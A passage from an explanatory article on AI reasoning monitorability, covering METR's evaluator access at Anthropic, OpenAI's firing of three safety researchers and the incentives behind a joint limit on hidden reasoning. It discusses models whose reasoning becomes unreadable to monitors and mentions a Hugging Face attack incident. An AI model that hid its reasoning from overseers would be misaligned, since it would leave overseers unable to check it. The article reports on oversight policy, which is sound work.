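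METR could still publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers have to trust its judgement, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A depth figure would depend less on the evaluator's judgement if the method of calculation were public. Readers would mainly have to trust that the evaluator received accurate information.

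### What evaluators may see

Anthropic's agreement with METR, which it announced on 15 October 2026, gives outsiders unusually broad access but by default excludes model architecture. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

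Despite the exclusion, Anthropic said it would generally seek to share architectural information that was highly relevant to a risk assessment. But Anthropic decides what is relevant, and an evaluator who doesn't know the design may not know what to ask about it. METR could notice that a model had become much better at reasoning without a CoT and ask why, but Anthropic would already have trained the model by then.

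Access to raw CoTs has been easier to arrange. Several developers gave METR raw CoTs from internal models for a risk assessment in early 2026. With raw CoTs, an evaluator can test four of Davies and Bearman's five indicators, but not whether the CoT is necessary.

Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators published, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

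Evaluators may also hold back when nothing formally restricts them. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that OpenAI's edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had drafted and redacted the report with some concern that it could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access may hesitate to accuse it of breaking a promise.

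### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October, had been trying to turn general support for monitorability into a firm agreement. Korbak and Balesni led the writing of the 2025 position paper, and Wang co-wrote it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal by August for companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, who had drafted a similar proposal, and he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

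After The Information's report on Astra's architecture, OpenAI began to investigate the leak. The Journal reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher they were suspected of leaking to. Balesni says the outside researcher was Greenblatt. OpenAI fired the three a week later. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

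The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. Korbak says it cited his contact with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. Korbak believes he was really fired because he had warned for months about the loss of monitorability.

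OpenAI denies this. On 9 October, its research leaders repeated that the three had mishandled sensitive information and said there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

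The public evidence doesn't show whether the three different reasons came from three separate violations or from a search for pretexts. A company that finds a leak has good reason to investigate people who were talking to the suspected recipient, and may have legal reasons to keep its findings private. But the researchers say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has not publicly described the further breach.

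In an open letter of 8 October, the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes the letter's argument that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability".

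OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is weaker than the letter's request that OpenAI stop reducing monitorability, because OpenAI didn't say what the commitment would be or what it would do in the meantime. The blogger thezvi welcomes the statement in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it strongly supported them.

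Whoever is right about them, the dismissals make other promises harder to verify, because Redwood's method of checking depth relies on frank interviews with staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which would help even if OpenAI had been entirely justified in firing the three.

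### A promise that one company keeps alone

Since the benefits of readable reasoning go to everyone, a company that limits hidden reasoning alone may lose by it. Suppose there are three leading companies. Each one that keeps to a limit loses 5 in sales and efficiency, and gives each of the three, itself included, a benefit of 3, because serious incidents become less likely. (The numbers are invented.) The results for a single company are then

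- it alone keeps the limit: 3 − 5 = −2
- all three keep it: 9 − 5 = 4
- it breaks the limit while the other two keep it: 6

All three companies would be better off with a joint promise than with none, but each would do better still by breaking it. If a breach also lost a company 3 in reputation, the company would end up with only 3, less than it would get by keeping the promise. It would lose that reputation only if outsiders could detect the breach.

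Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will have this effect, but they recognise that Astra is a discouraging case. OpenAI reported the fall in monitorability, attracted heavy criticism, including from a US senator, and released the model anyway. The loss of reputation was evidently not large enough to stop it. But OpenAI had not broken a specific promise, and a company that did might suffer more.

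Companies do devote some resources to oversight on their own. TNW reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring its own systems takes 20% of computing. The company doing the monitoring gets much of the benefit, because it catches its own agents before they cause trouble. A limit on architecture also benefits the company that adopts it, but its main value may be in stopping a race, which no company can do alone.

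A company reluctant to go first could make a conditional promise, such as staying below a certain depth as long as named competitors did the same. If they refused, the company would have given up little. OpenAI's statement about an industry-wide commitment could become such a promise if OpenAI added a figure, a method of calculation and a way for others to check it.

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman still described disclosure as voluntary and found no standard test for comparing companies. They discuss several proposals but mention no joint agreement to limit latent reasoning. In October, a commenter quoted by thezvi described "ongoing efforts to push a cross-lab monitorability standard" and named the three fired researchers as central to them. Leading AI executives signed a White House accord in September that includes independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it does not specify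 how to carry it out.

A joint standard would need one method of measuring depth, since Google DeepMind's and Redwood's methods give very different figures for the same model. It would also need evaluators who could apply that method at every company. A proposed rule under discussion in October would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but comparisons would then depend on separate teams making the same judgements about which parts of each design count as readable. Open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are easier to assess, because anyone can calculate their depth from the published design, whether or not their developers adopt the standard.
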